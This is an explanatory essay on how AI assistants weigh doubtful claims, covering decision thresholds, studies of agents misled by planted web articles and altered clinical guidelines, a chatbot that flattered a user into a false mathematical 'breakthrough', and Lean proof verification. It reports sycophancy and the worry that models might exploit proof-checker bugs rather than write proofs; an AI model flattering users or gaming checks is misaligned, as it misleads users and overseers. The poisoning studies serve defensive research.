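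Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But any sensible forecaster who is unsure will appear to underestimate the largest changes, because nobody can foresee all of them. Measured from prediction to outcome, Opus 5.5 slightly overestimated changes. When it predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the actual gain averaged about 0.8 (0.49 divided by the fitted slope of 0.61).

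So a model's plausibility judgments are informative about results it has never seen. But the model may still be repeating accepted opinion, which is often right. All eight tasks came from past public competitions on the website Kaggle, where people have written at length about what works, and a model could do well by applying that advice to new cases. Such knowledge may also be less reliable in unfamiliar settings. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) found in *Snake Oil or Panacea?* that systems using language models to predict human behaviour could make badly wrong predictions under new experimental conditions, sometimes reversing the true relationship.

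Researchers could find out by scoring models separately on results that experts expected and results that surprised them. Suppose one result in six is a surprise, and a model is right about 95% of the expected results and 20% of the surprises. Its overall accuracy would be about 82%, the same as Opus 5.5's. It would be a good guide to which experiments to run first, but it would still reject four out of five real surprises.

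## What should an assistant do when it cannot tell?

A doctor who thinks a lump is probably harmless may still order a biopsy, because missing a cancer is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. An assistant can likewise decide what to do about a doubtful claim by weighing the harm of each possible mistake, without first settling whether the claim is true.

### When to act on a doubtful claim

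Let p be the probability that a claim is true. Acting on the claim costs C if it turns out to be false, and ignoring it costs B if it turns out to be true. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C and ignoring costs p × B. Acting is therefore the better choice when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

If ignoring a truth and acting on a falsehood are equally bad, the threshold for acting on a claim is 50%. If ignoring a truth is 19 times worse, the threshold is 1/(19 + 1), or 5%. If acting on a falsehood is 19 times worse, the threshold is 95%.

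Different actions can require different levels of confidence in the same claim. Suppose a patient tells an assistant that a clinic has diagnosed them with a disease the assistant doesn't recognise, and that people with this disease must not take the blood thinner the patient is on. The costs in the table are invented.

| Action | Cost of acting if the claim is false (C) | Cost of not acting if it is true (B) | Threshold |
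|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the disease | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Tell the patient to ring the clinic today | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Tell the patient to stop the drug now | 19 | 1 | 95% |

If the assistant thinks the claim is 30% likely to be true, it should look up the disease and tell the patient to ring the clinic, but it should not tell the patient to stop the drug. Stopping a blood thinner by mistake could cause a stroke. Waiting adds little risk as long as the clinic can answer within hours, which is part of why the assistant should be very confident in the claim before telling the patient to stop.

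A check is worth making only if its result could change what happens next. The clinic's answer could move the probability from 30% to nearly 0% or nearly 100%. Asking a second chatbot that has read the same web pages would probably change very little.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, recommends imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message. If 300 of the 1,000 patients are right about the disease and 700 are mistaken, telling everyone to stop the drug endangers the 700, and telling everyone that the disease doesn't exist misleads the 300. Ringing the clinic is reasonable advice for all of them. Anthropic uses the exercise mainly for requests that someone might misuse, but the reasoning is similar. A request may be too dangerous to grant even if only one sender in a million means harm, or fine to grant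 even if most do.

The patient often knows better than the assistant what they could lose from a wrong decision. Someone who has already had a stroke has more to lose by stopping the drug. This is a good reason for an assistant to tell users how sure it is, so that they can decide whether that is sure enough to act on.

### Possible replies

An assistant that can't tell whether a claim is true has at least six possible replies, and it can combine several of them.

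| Reply | If the claim is true | If the claim is fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the claim | Helps the user at once | Spreads the fabrication |
| Deny the claim | Turns the user against a correct source | Corrects the user |
| Say "I don't know this term" | Accurate, but not much help alone | Accurate, and gives the fabrication no support |
| Ask where the claim comes from | May bring out good evidence | May reveal that there is none |
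| Search | Usually finds reports of it | Finds nothing, or finds planted pages |
| Help on the condition that the claim is true | Helps, with a caveat | Does less harm if the user notices the condition |

When an assistant has no record of something, it should say so rather than claim that the thing does not exist. Suppose an assistant's training data ends in 2019, and a man writes that his haematologist has diagnosed VEXAS syndrome, which was named in 2020, and asks what to expect. If the assistant answers that there is no such disease and that he may have misheard, it is making a medical claim without evidence, and he may lose trust in a doctor who was right.

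The assistant could instead answer, "I have no record of a disease called VEXAS. My training data ends in 2019, so the name may be newer. Does the doctor's letter mention a gene or a test result?" If the man then copies out a line about a mutation in the UBA1 gene, the assistant can explain what is known about that gene and suggest questions for his next appointment, while making clear that the diagnosis comes from the letter.

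The second answer would also have been accurate if he had asked about bixonimania, the invented eye disease. "I have no record of this" describes only what the assistant knows, so it can be true whether or not the disease exists. But a user may hear it as a polite denial, so the assistant should also say whether it would expect to have a record if the claim were true.

Whether an unsure assistant should give its best guess or say that it doesn't know depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how bad a wrong answer would be. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 10,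 8, 0, −4 and −20 points. A hedged answer is then better than no answer when it is more than 33% likely to be right, and a confident answer is better than a hedged one above 89%. If the question is about a drug dose and a confident wrong answer is worth −100, the second threshold rises to 98%.

Saying only "I don't know" can also be a poor reply. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the drug. Guessing that it's ibuprofen breaks the rules, but so does replying "I can't answer that", which gives the user nothing to do next.

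Questions take up the user's time, so OpenAI tells its models to check the context, files or the web before asking, and to weigh the inconvenience of a question against the harm of a wrong assumption. Checking these first works well for a population figure, but the best evidence for a diagnosis may be a letter that only the patient has, so it makes sense to ask early in that case.

An assistant should be careful when its help depends on a claim it cannot verify. Anthropic allows Claude to explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the assumption clear, but asks it to be more careful with alternative medicine, where people could come to harm. A patient who asks about an unfamiliar disease may take an explanation of its symptoms as confirmation that the disease is real. The assistant therefore has to state its assumption openly, for example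 "if the clinic has confirmed this diagnosis". It should also prefer help that would still be useful if the assumption is false, such as advice on what to bring to an appointment.

### What a search can settle

A search is weaker evidence of whether something is real the more often it also finds pages about invented things. Suppose it finds pages for 98% of real diseases and 5% of invented ones. Finding a page then multiplies the odds that a disease is real by about 20, and finding nothing divides them by almost 50. If people who invent diseases start publishing pages about them, and a search finds pages for 90% of invented diseases, finding a page multiplies the odds by only 1.1.

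A search can correct an assistant that denies widely reported news, such as the capture of Maduro, but it was much less useful against the bixonimania hoax before people discovered it.

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when fabricators publish. They wrote 540 false claims, each about something that doesn't exist, such as a new product or an extra member of a pop group. Six AI agents, programs that use a language model to take actions such as searching, discussed each claim for ten rounds. One agent was told to promote the claim and publish articles supporting it on a simulated web. In each round, the other five, who had no such instructions, searched this web, read messages from other agents, updated their private notes, and accepted the claim, rejected it or remained uncertain. Those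 that accepted it also published an article.

After the discussion, the researchers asked the agents for recommendations on 260 of the topics, such as which three members of the pop group to follow. The agents answered once from what they had already seen and once after a new search.

| Model | Accepted the claim when asked alone | Accepted it after ten rounds | Recommended the invented item | Recommended it after a new search |
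|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35% | 16% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 40% | 15% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50% | 36% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 95% | 76% | 73% |

Searching again reduced the error by only two to five percentage points in all ten models tested, because the new search still covered the planted articles.

Although the study is about beliefs spreading through a network, the agents seem to have believed the claims mostly because of search. Yu and colleagues switched the sources of information on and off for one small model, Qwen3-8B. It accepted 85% of the claims with search alone, but only 28% with conversation alone. When a search returned ten pages and only one was planted, it still accepted 88%. Acceptance also stayed above 80% when the five ordinary agents never published anything.

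Copies of a claim may influence stronger models more. In one trial, a GPT-5.5 agent considered the claim that Xiaomi had released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan. In the first round, it found one article about the Rowan and two genuine pages about other Xiaomi wristbands. It answered "uncertain" because it had no independent evidence, which was a very good answer. In the second round, its search returned three articles about the Rowan, two of them by agents that had accepted the claim, and another agent sent a message citing an article as proof. The agent then accepted the claim and published its own article, although nobody had supplied new evidence and the copies only made one source look like several.

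Yu and colleagues cite a similar case outside the laboratory. In a 2026 investigation, paid services filled the web with promotional articles about a smart wristband that didn't exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it.

All 540 claims were false, so the study can't show whether the agents were too trusting in general. A real wristband announced this morning may also have only one article about it, and an agent that rejected it would be wrong. Accepting the impossible claims is harder to excuse, because some of them contradicted a mathematical definition or a law of physics, and no article should have been enough to establish those. Four Qwen models accepted 82% of the impossible claims.

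Corrections reduced acceptance of false claims more than general advice did. A reminder to judge the evidence independently reduced Qwen3-8B's acceptance from 84% to 80%, and labelling the genuine background pages as official sources barely changed it. Articles refuting the particular claim reduced acceptance to 57%, and a fact-check notice sent to every agent reduced it to 28%. But the notice simply declared the claim false, and the study didn't test the same notice on a true claim. A model that believes an article without checking it may well believe a mistaken notice too, and reject a claim that is true.

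### Altered documents and misleading truths

A search can also return a genuine document that someone has changed. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 500 hospital cases. For each case, the model saw an excerpt from a clinical guideline and a copy with one alteration, and had to choose the more trustworthy version. The models chose the altered version 41% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

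The models did best when the alteration was a label marking the guideline as outdated, choosing that version only 12% of the time. They did worst on changes that could hurt a patient, choosing the altered version 62% of the time when it left out a drug warning and 54% of the time when it gave a wrong dose. In two-thirds of all wrong choices, the model described the two versions as equivalent, so it had apparently missed the difference.

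The models also chose whichever version came first about 73% of the time. They did so 82% of the time when the first version was the genuine guideline and 63% when it was the altered one. Omar and colleagues conclude that this preference dominated the models' choices, but the main problem was that the models could hardly tell the two versions apart (a d′ of only about 0.6). With the same ability to tell them apart and no preference for either position, they would have been right about 62% of the time instead of 59%.

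The models' confidence also did little to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. It averaged 0.75 when they were right and 0.65 when they were wrong, and only two of the 21 models were significantly more confident in their right answers. The best model, DeepSeek Reasoner, chose correctly 78% of the time.

The test didn't let the models search or decline to choose. In practice, an assistant could get the guideline directly from the medical society that issued it, which would be far more reliable than judging from the wording which of two copies is genuine.

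A set of accurate documents can suggest something false. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) used 1,090 rumours that circulated on Twitter during six news events. For each rumour, a language model selected true information about the event and arranged it in a series of posts that hinted at the rumour without stating it as fact. Other models then read the posts and judged whether they supported the rumour.

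One set of posts concerned the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. Early posts placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, at the scene, and later ones reported his death. A model inferred that he was the first victim, though the posts did not establish who died first. In another set, about a siege at a Sydney café, a count of 13 people became 13 hostages.

Twelve of the 14 models, most of them now old, accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Some rumours were unverified rather than false, so the models may have been right about a few, but the posts did not establish that those rumours were true.

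Asking for more opinions didn't solve the problem. When five copies of a model read the same posts and voted, the majority accepted 60–75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. When another model reviewed the posts and the five reports, it accepted 58–70%. Because all five copies rely on the same posts, they can all make the same unsupported inference.

Hu and colleagues also built a program that checks whether any single post would establish the claim if the post were accurate. For example, reports of delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers may suggest that an airport has closed, but an official notice of the closure would establish it. If the posts promoted a claim but none would establish it, the program warned the model. The model could also now answer "uncertain". With these changes, the accuracy of four models rose by 6 to 29 percentage points.

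That improvement is less impressive than it looks. The test contained 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and it counted "uncertain" as a correct answer for any rumour, so a model that never accepted a claim would have scored 66%. With the program's help, the four models scored 68–77% in the version of the test where they did best. Some of the gain may also have come from letting them answer "uncertain", which they couldn't do before.

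Still, looking for direct support is useful. The program found it for 39% of the true claims and 6% of the rumours, so finding it multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about six. Failing to find it reduces the odds by only about a third. An assistant that rejected every claim for which it found no direct support would reject most of the true ones in this test.

### How to weigh the sources

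An assistant that has found some sources can ask four questions about them.

1. Where did the claim start? The assistant should trace it to the earliest source it can find and check that this source actually states the claim. For a guideline, that means the copy published by the body that wrote it.
2. Are the other sources independent? Articles that cite one another, or that all rely on the same press release, count as one source. A second clinic that has seen its own patients counts as another.
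3. Who would gain if people believed it? A motive matters most when the source would probably have said the same thing even if it were false. Companies profit from announcing real products too, so a motive alone doesn't show that a claim is false.
4. What should be findable if the claim were true? The answer depends on the kind of claim and how old it is.

The GPT-5.5 agent could have applied these questions to the Smart Band Rowan. The claim started with an article by an unknown author, and later articles added nothing to it. A manufacturer or seller could profit from such an article. If Xiaomi had released the wristband in 2022, as the article claimed, there should by now be a page on the company's site, listings in shops and complaints from owners. Their absence would be strong evidence that the product doesn't exist, although a lack of complaints would not be evidence on the day of a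 launch.

The fourth question also keeps the assistant from demanding evidence that a true claim couldn't be expected to have. A disease with two known patients will not have a large clinical trial, but it should have a case report that names its doctors and a hospital someone can contact. If these are missing, the assistant can give the user that specific reason for doubt. If they are present but the assistant can't check them, it can tell the user who could.

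### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic asks Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and considers it dishonest to be deliberately vague to avoid controversy. OpenAI asks its models to mention uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, especially when a mistake could be serious.

However, OpenAI also tells its models to express uncertainty in everyday words and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. This makes for natural conversation, but "I'm not sure" could describe a claim with a 2% chance of being true or one with a 40% chance. A patient who would ring a clinic only if the chance were at least 5% needs to know which it is.

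OpenAI tells its models to use reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. It also tells them to look up facts that may have changed, and not to let the user's phrasing change the facts in an answer. Models often break that last rule when a question assumes a false claim is true. Anthropic asks Claude to base its beliefs on evidence and sound reasoning, and says it might give Claude separate guidance on how to weigh more and less reliable search results.

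Anthropic and OpenAI differ most clearly on official bodies. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. OpenAI asks its models to give each view attention in proportion to both its acceptance and its evidence. Acceptance can lag behind evidence. Before doctors accepted that a bacterium causes ulcers, an assistant that gave weight to acceptance would have told patients less about the bacterium than the evidence justified.

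A model needs good judgement to disagree with experts safely. If it is nearly as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, as most of the models that compared clinical guidelines were, it has little basis for overruling a health agency. The agency's position is also evidence, because its experts have usually reviewed studies that the assistant hasn't read. When the agency's position and other evidence conflict, the assistant can report the official position, describe the evidence against it and say how strong that evidence is. It should still require a very high probability that it is right before suggesting that someone change a drug. OpenAI's rule on medical questions, which is to inform the user but leave definitive advice to a professional, leads to much the same answer.

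This difference between the companies doesn't matter for many unfamiliar claims, because no official body has taken a position on them. A health agency, for example, is unlikely to have stated that bixonimania doesn't exist before anyone asked about it. Anthropic warns Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, which matters in such cases because an assistant may default to saying as little as possible.

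In August 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec to clarify how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A published rule only describes what a company wants, so it has to be tested against what the models do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well models follow OpenAI's rules.

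## How should an assistant treat a user who claims a discovery?

In May 2025 a corporate recruiter living near Toronto asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over the next three weeks it persuaded him that they had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break internet encryption. He asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and ChatGPT reassured him that it was. He wrote to government agencies to warn them. He stopped believing in the theory after describing it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero. The New York Times reported his story that August in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*.

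A month later, the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2025) published *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a post on the forum LessWrong with a test for people in his position. Its warning signs include a long conversation, a user who has never published research in the field, and a theory that uses words like "recursive" and "quantum". Another is that the chatbot praises the user, and may even say that their doubts show the theory is valid.

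The test has three steps:

1. Give a written summary to a different model with its memory switched off, and ask for a critical analysis. The user should not say whose work it is, because models tend to praise work that a user presents as their own, and should decide beforehand how much weight the answer will get.
2. Turn the idea into a specific prediction, register it publicly, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
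3. Write the shortest clear version and ask other people for comments.

eggsyntax also warns against taking a critical answer back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain it away.

The first step takes almost no effort, and a fresh model did help the recruiter. But eggsyntax also promises that a real breakthrough will survive the test, and gives no evidence for this, such as results from trying the prompt on true discoveries the model hadn't seen.

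False rejection is harmful here too. One reader said the list of signs matched their project so closely that they felt "crushed and humiliated". They kept working on it with a sense of dread, and the experts they wrote to never answered. The reader warned that such advice could also discourage people whose ideas are sensible.

### The mathematics of 2026

Until recently, an assistant could reject almost every claim to have just solved a famous mathematical problem and rarely be wrong. In 2026, AI systems began to solve such problems in large numbers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) wrote in early December that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that this was unprecedented in the history of science.

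The most famous case was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong. An assistant that relied on that record alone would have rejected this correct proof.

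OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two depended on. Three out of 722 is a very low error rate, though one day isn't long enough to find every mistake.

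Some of the year's results came from people whom an expert might once have ignored. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had worked for seven years on a problem posed by Paul Erdős when he received an unexpected email with the answer. BBC Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma* reports that an amateur had solved it, and Linternaute's *Mathématiques : l'homme qui travaillait depuis 7 ans à déchiffrer une énigme* (2026) adds that the amateur used AI. A neurosurgery resident proved Crouzeix's conjecture with a language model. In July, two people announced on Twitter that old conjectures were false, including one that was 153 years old, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

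An assistant can't treat "this conjecture has been proved" as a sign that the user is a crank. If the user is passing on news, a search will usually settle whether it's true, and a model whose training data ends before November 2026 has no grounds for denying that someone proved the Riemann hypothesis. A user who says "I have proved it" is making a different claim, and such claims are true at a different rate.

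### How far should the prior move?

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them. Earlier, in August, a commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI's model had solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures it tried.

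These figures describe how often a strong model succeeds when it attempts a problem, but an assistant needs to know how often a person who claims success is right. For OpenAI that share is much higher than 9%, because the company didn't publish thousands of failed attempts as proofs. For users it is probably much lower. A chatbot that flatters people will tell many of them that a failed attempt succeeded, and nobody filters those claims before they reach the next assistant.

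The numbers of claims below are invented. The last column gives the probability that a claim is true after seeing evidence that is 50 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

| Who claims to have solved a famous problem | True claims | False claims | Share true | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users, 2024 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| Users, 2026 | 100 | 200,000 | 0.05% | 2.4% |
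| A leading laboratory, 2026 | 700 | 20 | 97% | 99.9% |

In this example, the prior probability that a user's claim is true rises fiftyfold, but a typical claim is still almost certainly false. If chatbots had multiplied the false claims by 100 as well, the prior would not have risen. A wave of real results is therefore a reason to check users' claims more often, but it is weak evidence about what share of them are true.

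A user who gives a precise problem to a strong model and comes back with five pages of ordinary mathematics deserves a much higher prior than one who comes back with a theory of everything. In July 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to produce a short proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which was more than 50 years old, and timed the announcement to the model's public release (Howlett, 2026, *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*). In August, the company estimated that the tokens needed to find solutions to ten open problems would cost about $2,000 at its public prices (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

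The user's training probably matters less than it used to. Alpöge is an expert, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end (quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026). If the model does most of the research, the fact that a user is a neurosurgeon is weaker evidence about whether the discovery is real. Expertise still helps a user notice when the model is wrong.

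### Checks in order of cost

An assistant that can easily check a claim doesn't have to decide beforehand exactly how likely it is to be true. Checks that take minutes are a sensible place to start, because most false breakthroughs should fail one of them.

The first step is to state the claim precisely, in a sentence or two that could turn out to be false. According to eggsyntax, many supposed breakthroughs fail here because they use vague terms and make no definite claim about the world. An assistant can help by proposing a precise version and asking whether that is what the user means.

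The next step is to search for earlier work. Another reader of the post recommends asking a model whether prior work exists rather than whether the idea is novel, because models too readily answer yes to the second question. The search may show that the result is a known theorem, that someone has published a counterexample, or that someone else recently proved it.

Then the assistant can test the claim on small cases. Suppose a user claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. It is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the claim is false. Passing many tests does not prove a claim like this. Computers have checked more than 12 trillion cases of the Riemann hypothesis without finding an exception, and mathematicians still consider it unproved.

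For a claim about the physical world, the next check is a prediction that could fail. The user should write down the expected result before running the experiment, so that they can't reinterpret the prediction afterwards. One reader objected that eggsyntax's standard was too strict, since scientists also do useful work by building instruments, explaining existing data or leaving the experiment to others. eggsyntax largely agreed, but worried that people who had been fooled would assume that any exception applied to them. An assistant talking to one person can avoid this problem by asking what kind of evidence that person's claim needs.

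A formal proof, which a computer can verify line by line, is the most laborious check in mathematics, but it now takes far less work than it used to. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. Some mathematicians now wait for this verification before announcing a result. Tristan Buckmaster held one back because it wasn't yet verified, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

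### What a proof in Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, a few axioms and theorems already proved. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, even if the author was confused or dishonest. This is useful to an assistant because praise from a chatbot doesn't affect the result.

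The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from what the user claims. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone might type this into Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. That statement compiles without an error, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

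Lean would at least reject any proof of that false statement. A worse mistake is a formal statement that is true but means something other than the claim. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a Lean formalisation of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Within minutes, another user pointed to a line that labelled its zeta function, the function the hypothesis is about, as a stub. A stub is a placeholder for code that nobody has written yet, so a theorem about it proves nothing about the real zeta function.

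Large companies' proofs can have the same gap. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and Xena reports that in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

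Xena gives questions to ask about any such proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers answered them for Alpöge's 17 million lines of code.

| Question | What can go wrong | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | A definition is subtly wrong | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library |
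| Does the code compile? | The author, or a chatbot, only says that it does | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | It proves a similar one | Two independent tools compared them and found a match |
| Is the proof valid? | A bug in the kernel lets a false proof through | Several independent checkers accepted it |

The fourth question became more pressing in 2026. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, so people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing a proof. Breitner had not seen a model do this without being told to. The remedy is to use several checkers written by different people, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner's own checker also comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. These checks can be quick, and Sutherland (2026) records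 in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker took under 28 minutes.

Confirming the formal statement can be hard even for experts. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to Xena, nobody is known to claim to have checked all the important ones. If the assistant misunderstood the user's claim, it may also repeat the mistake in the formal version. So it should translate the formal statement back into plain language, including the definitions, and ask the user to show the translation to someone who knows the field.

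### Physics and medicine

Lean can check that a physicist's equations follow from their assumptions, but it can't check whether the assumptions describe the world. That takes experiments, and physicists often have to rely on expert judgement in the meantime. Readers of the blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* argue about a physics paper written with a language model, and no program can settle the argument. One reader reports that a large publisher's journal has begun to use AI to write referee reports. If this is common, acceptance by a journal is less independent as evidence than it used to be.

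Medical evidence accumulates even more slowly. Suppose a user claims to have found a supplement that cures migraines, and the prior probability that they are right is 1 in 2,000. A positive trial with ordinary statistics multiplies the odds by about 16, which raises the probability to only 0.8%. By comparison, a Lean proof whose statement experts have confirmed can multiply the odds by many thousands. The trial may also have hidden flaws or fail to replicate. It takes months, and in that time the user might stop taking a drug that works.

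AI's success in mathematics shouldn't make the migraine cure much more plausible. AI may have advanced so quickly there partly because a computer can check the answers. When there is no quick check, an assistant can still help the user state the claim, find earlier trials and plan a fair comparison. It should say that the answer will take time, and it should be much more certain before supporting a change in treatment.

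### A reply that neither flatters nor dismisses

Suppose a user has spent three weeks with a chatbot on the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The user argues that an odd step multiplies a number by about three, but on average two halvings follow, so numbers shrink by about a quarter each time and must eventually reach 1. The chatbot called the argument historic, and the user wants to email it to professors.

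The claim is precise. If a search finds no accepted proof, the assistant can try the argument on a slightly different rule. If the rule is to triple and subtract one, the same averages apply, so the same argument would show that every number reaches 1. But under that rule 5 leads to 14, 7, 20, 10 and back to 5, so it never reaches 1. Since the argument would prove something false, it must have a gap.

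The assistant could reply:

"Your averaging argument is a good reason to expect these numbers to shrink, and mathematicians have used it too. But it doesn't prove the conjecture yet. If you subtract one instead of adding one, the averages are the same, but 5 goes to 14, 7, 20, 10 and back to 5. So a proof has to use the 'plus one' somewhere, and I can't find where yours does. Is there a step that depends on it? If so, I can check it. I'd wait before emailing anyone."

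The reply gives the user a calculation they can do by hand, so they don't have to decide which chatbot to trust. It would also help someone with a real proof, who could point to the missing step. The assistant could then help write the proof in Lean, where the statement of the conjecture takes only a few lines and is fairly easy to confirm.

If the user answers with praise from the first chatbot, the assistant should go back to the loop that starts at 5, because the praise doesn't change that loop. If the user mentions losing sleep or leaving a job over the work, the assistant should talk about that too, whether or not the proof is right.

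## Do warnings and training improve judgement or only add doubt?

Developers can try to improve an assistant's judgement by adding a warning to its instructions or training it on examples. Psychologists tried similar measures on people first, and many initially checked only whether people believed fewer falsehoods.

### Teaching people to spot fake news

Bad News is an online game that teaches players the tricks behind fake news. Psychologists call this approach inoculation because, like a vaccine, a small dose of manipulation is meant to help people resist larger doses later. In one test, people rated the reliability of 18 false headlines and three true ones before and after playing. Their trust in the false headlines fell more than that of a comparison group who played Tetris, but the main analysis excluded the true headlines.

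*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19, and counted the true headlines too. It measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that someone rates a random true headline above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. AUC does not depend on where the person sets the threshold for believing a headline. When the true and false headlines were comparable, neither game improved discrimination, and players became more inclined to call all news false.

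In one group of 1,771 people who played the game Go Viral!, AUC, a measure of how well people tell real news from fake, rose from 0.89 to 0.90, while their threshold for trusting news clearly rose. That test used only six headlines, and a group that starts at 0.89 has little room to improve. In another study of the game, players were better at telling real news from fake a week later, but so were people who had played Tetris. The follow-up used new headlines, which may have been easier.

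Other researchers disagree. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, reports that they also found no general shift towards doubt. Sander van der Linden, a co-author of the meta-analysis, helped to develop Bad News, but the analysis covers far more experiments than the earlier one. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, found that players judged news better when the game came with exercises that told them whether their answers were right.

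The evidence on simpler measures is less encouraging. Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that fact-checks and media-literacy tips reduced belief in falsehoods but also made people doubt accurate information. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment in which a general warning about misleading posts lowered belief in both true and false headlines. They argue that doubting true information can do more harm than believing false information. Someone who rejects good evidence about vaccines may go unvaccinated, which is worse than believing that phone masts spread COVID-19.

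Pfänder and Altay's 2025 meta-analysis of experiments on how people judge news found that participants doubted true news more than they believed false news. The experiments themselves may have made participants suspicious, since people seem to have a low threshold for belief in everyday life. If people do lean towards doubt, teaching them to doubt more addresses the smaller of their two errors, believing false news.

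### When most news is true

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) argue in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* that getting people to accept reliable news can matter more than getting them to reject falsehoods, because people see much more reliable news than false news. They cite estimates that unreliable sources supply about 5% of the news people read online in the United States and Europe. In experiments, people accept about 60% of true news and 30% of fake news.

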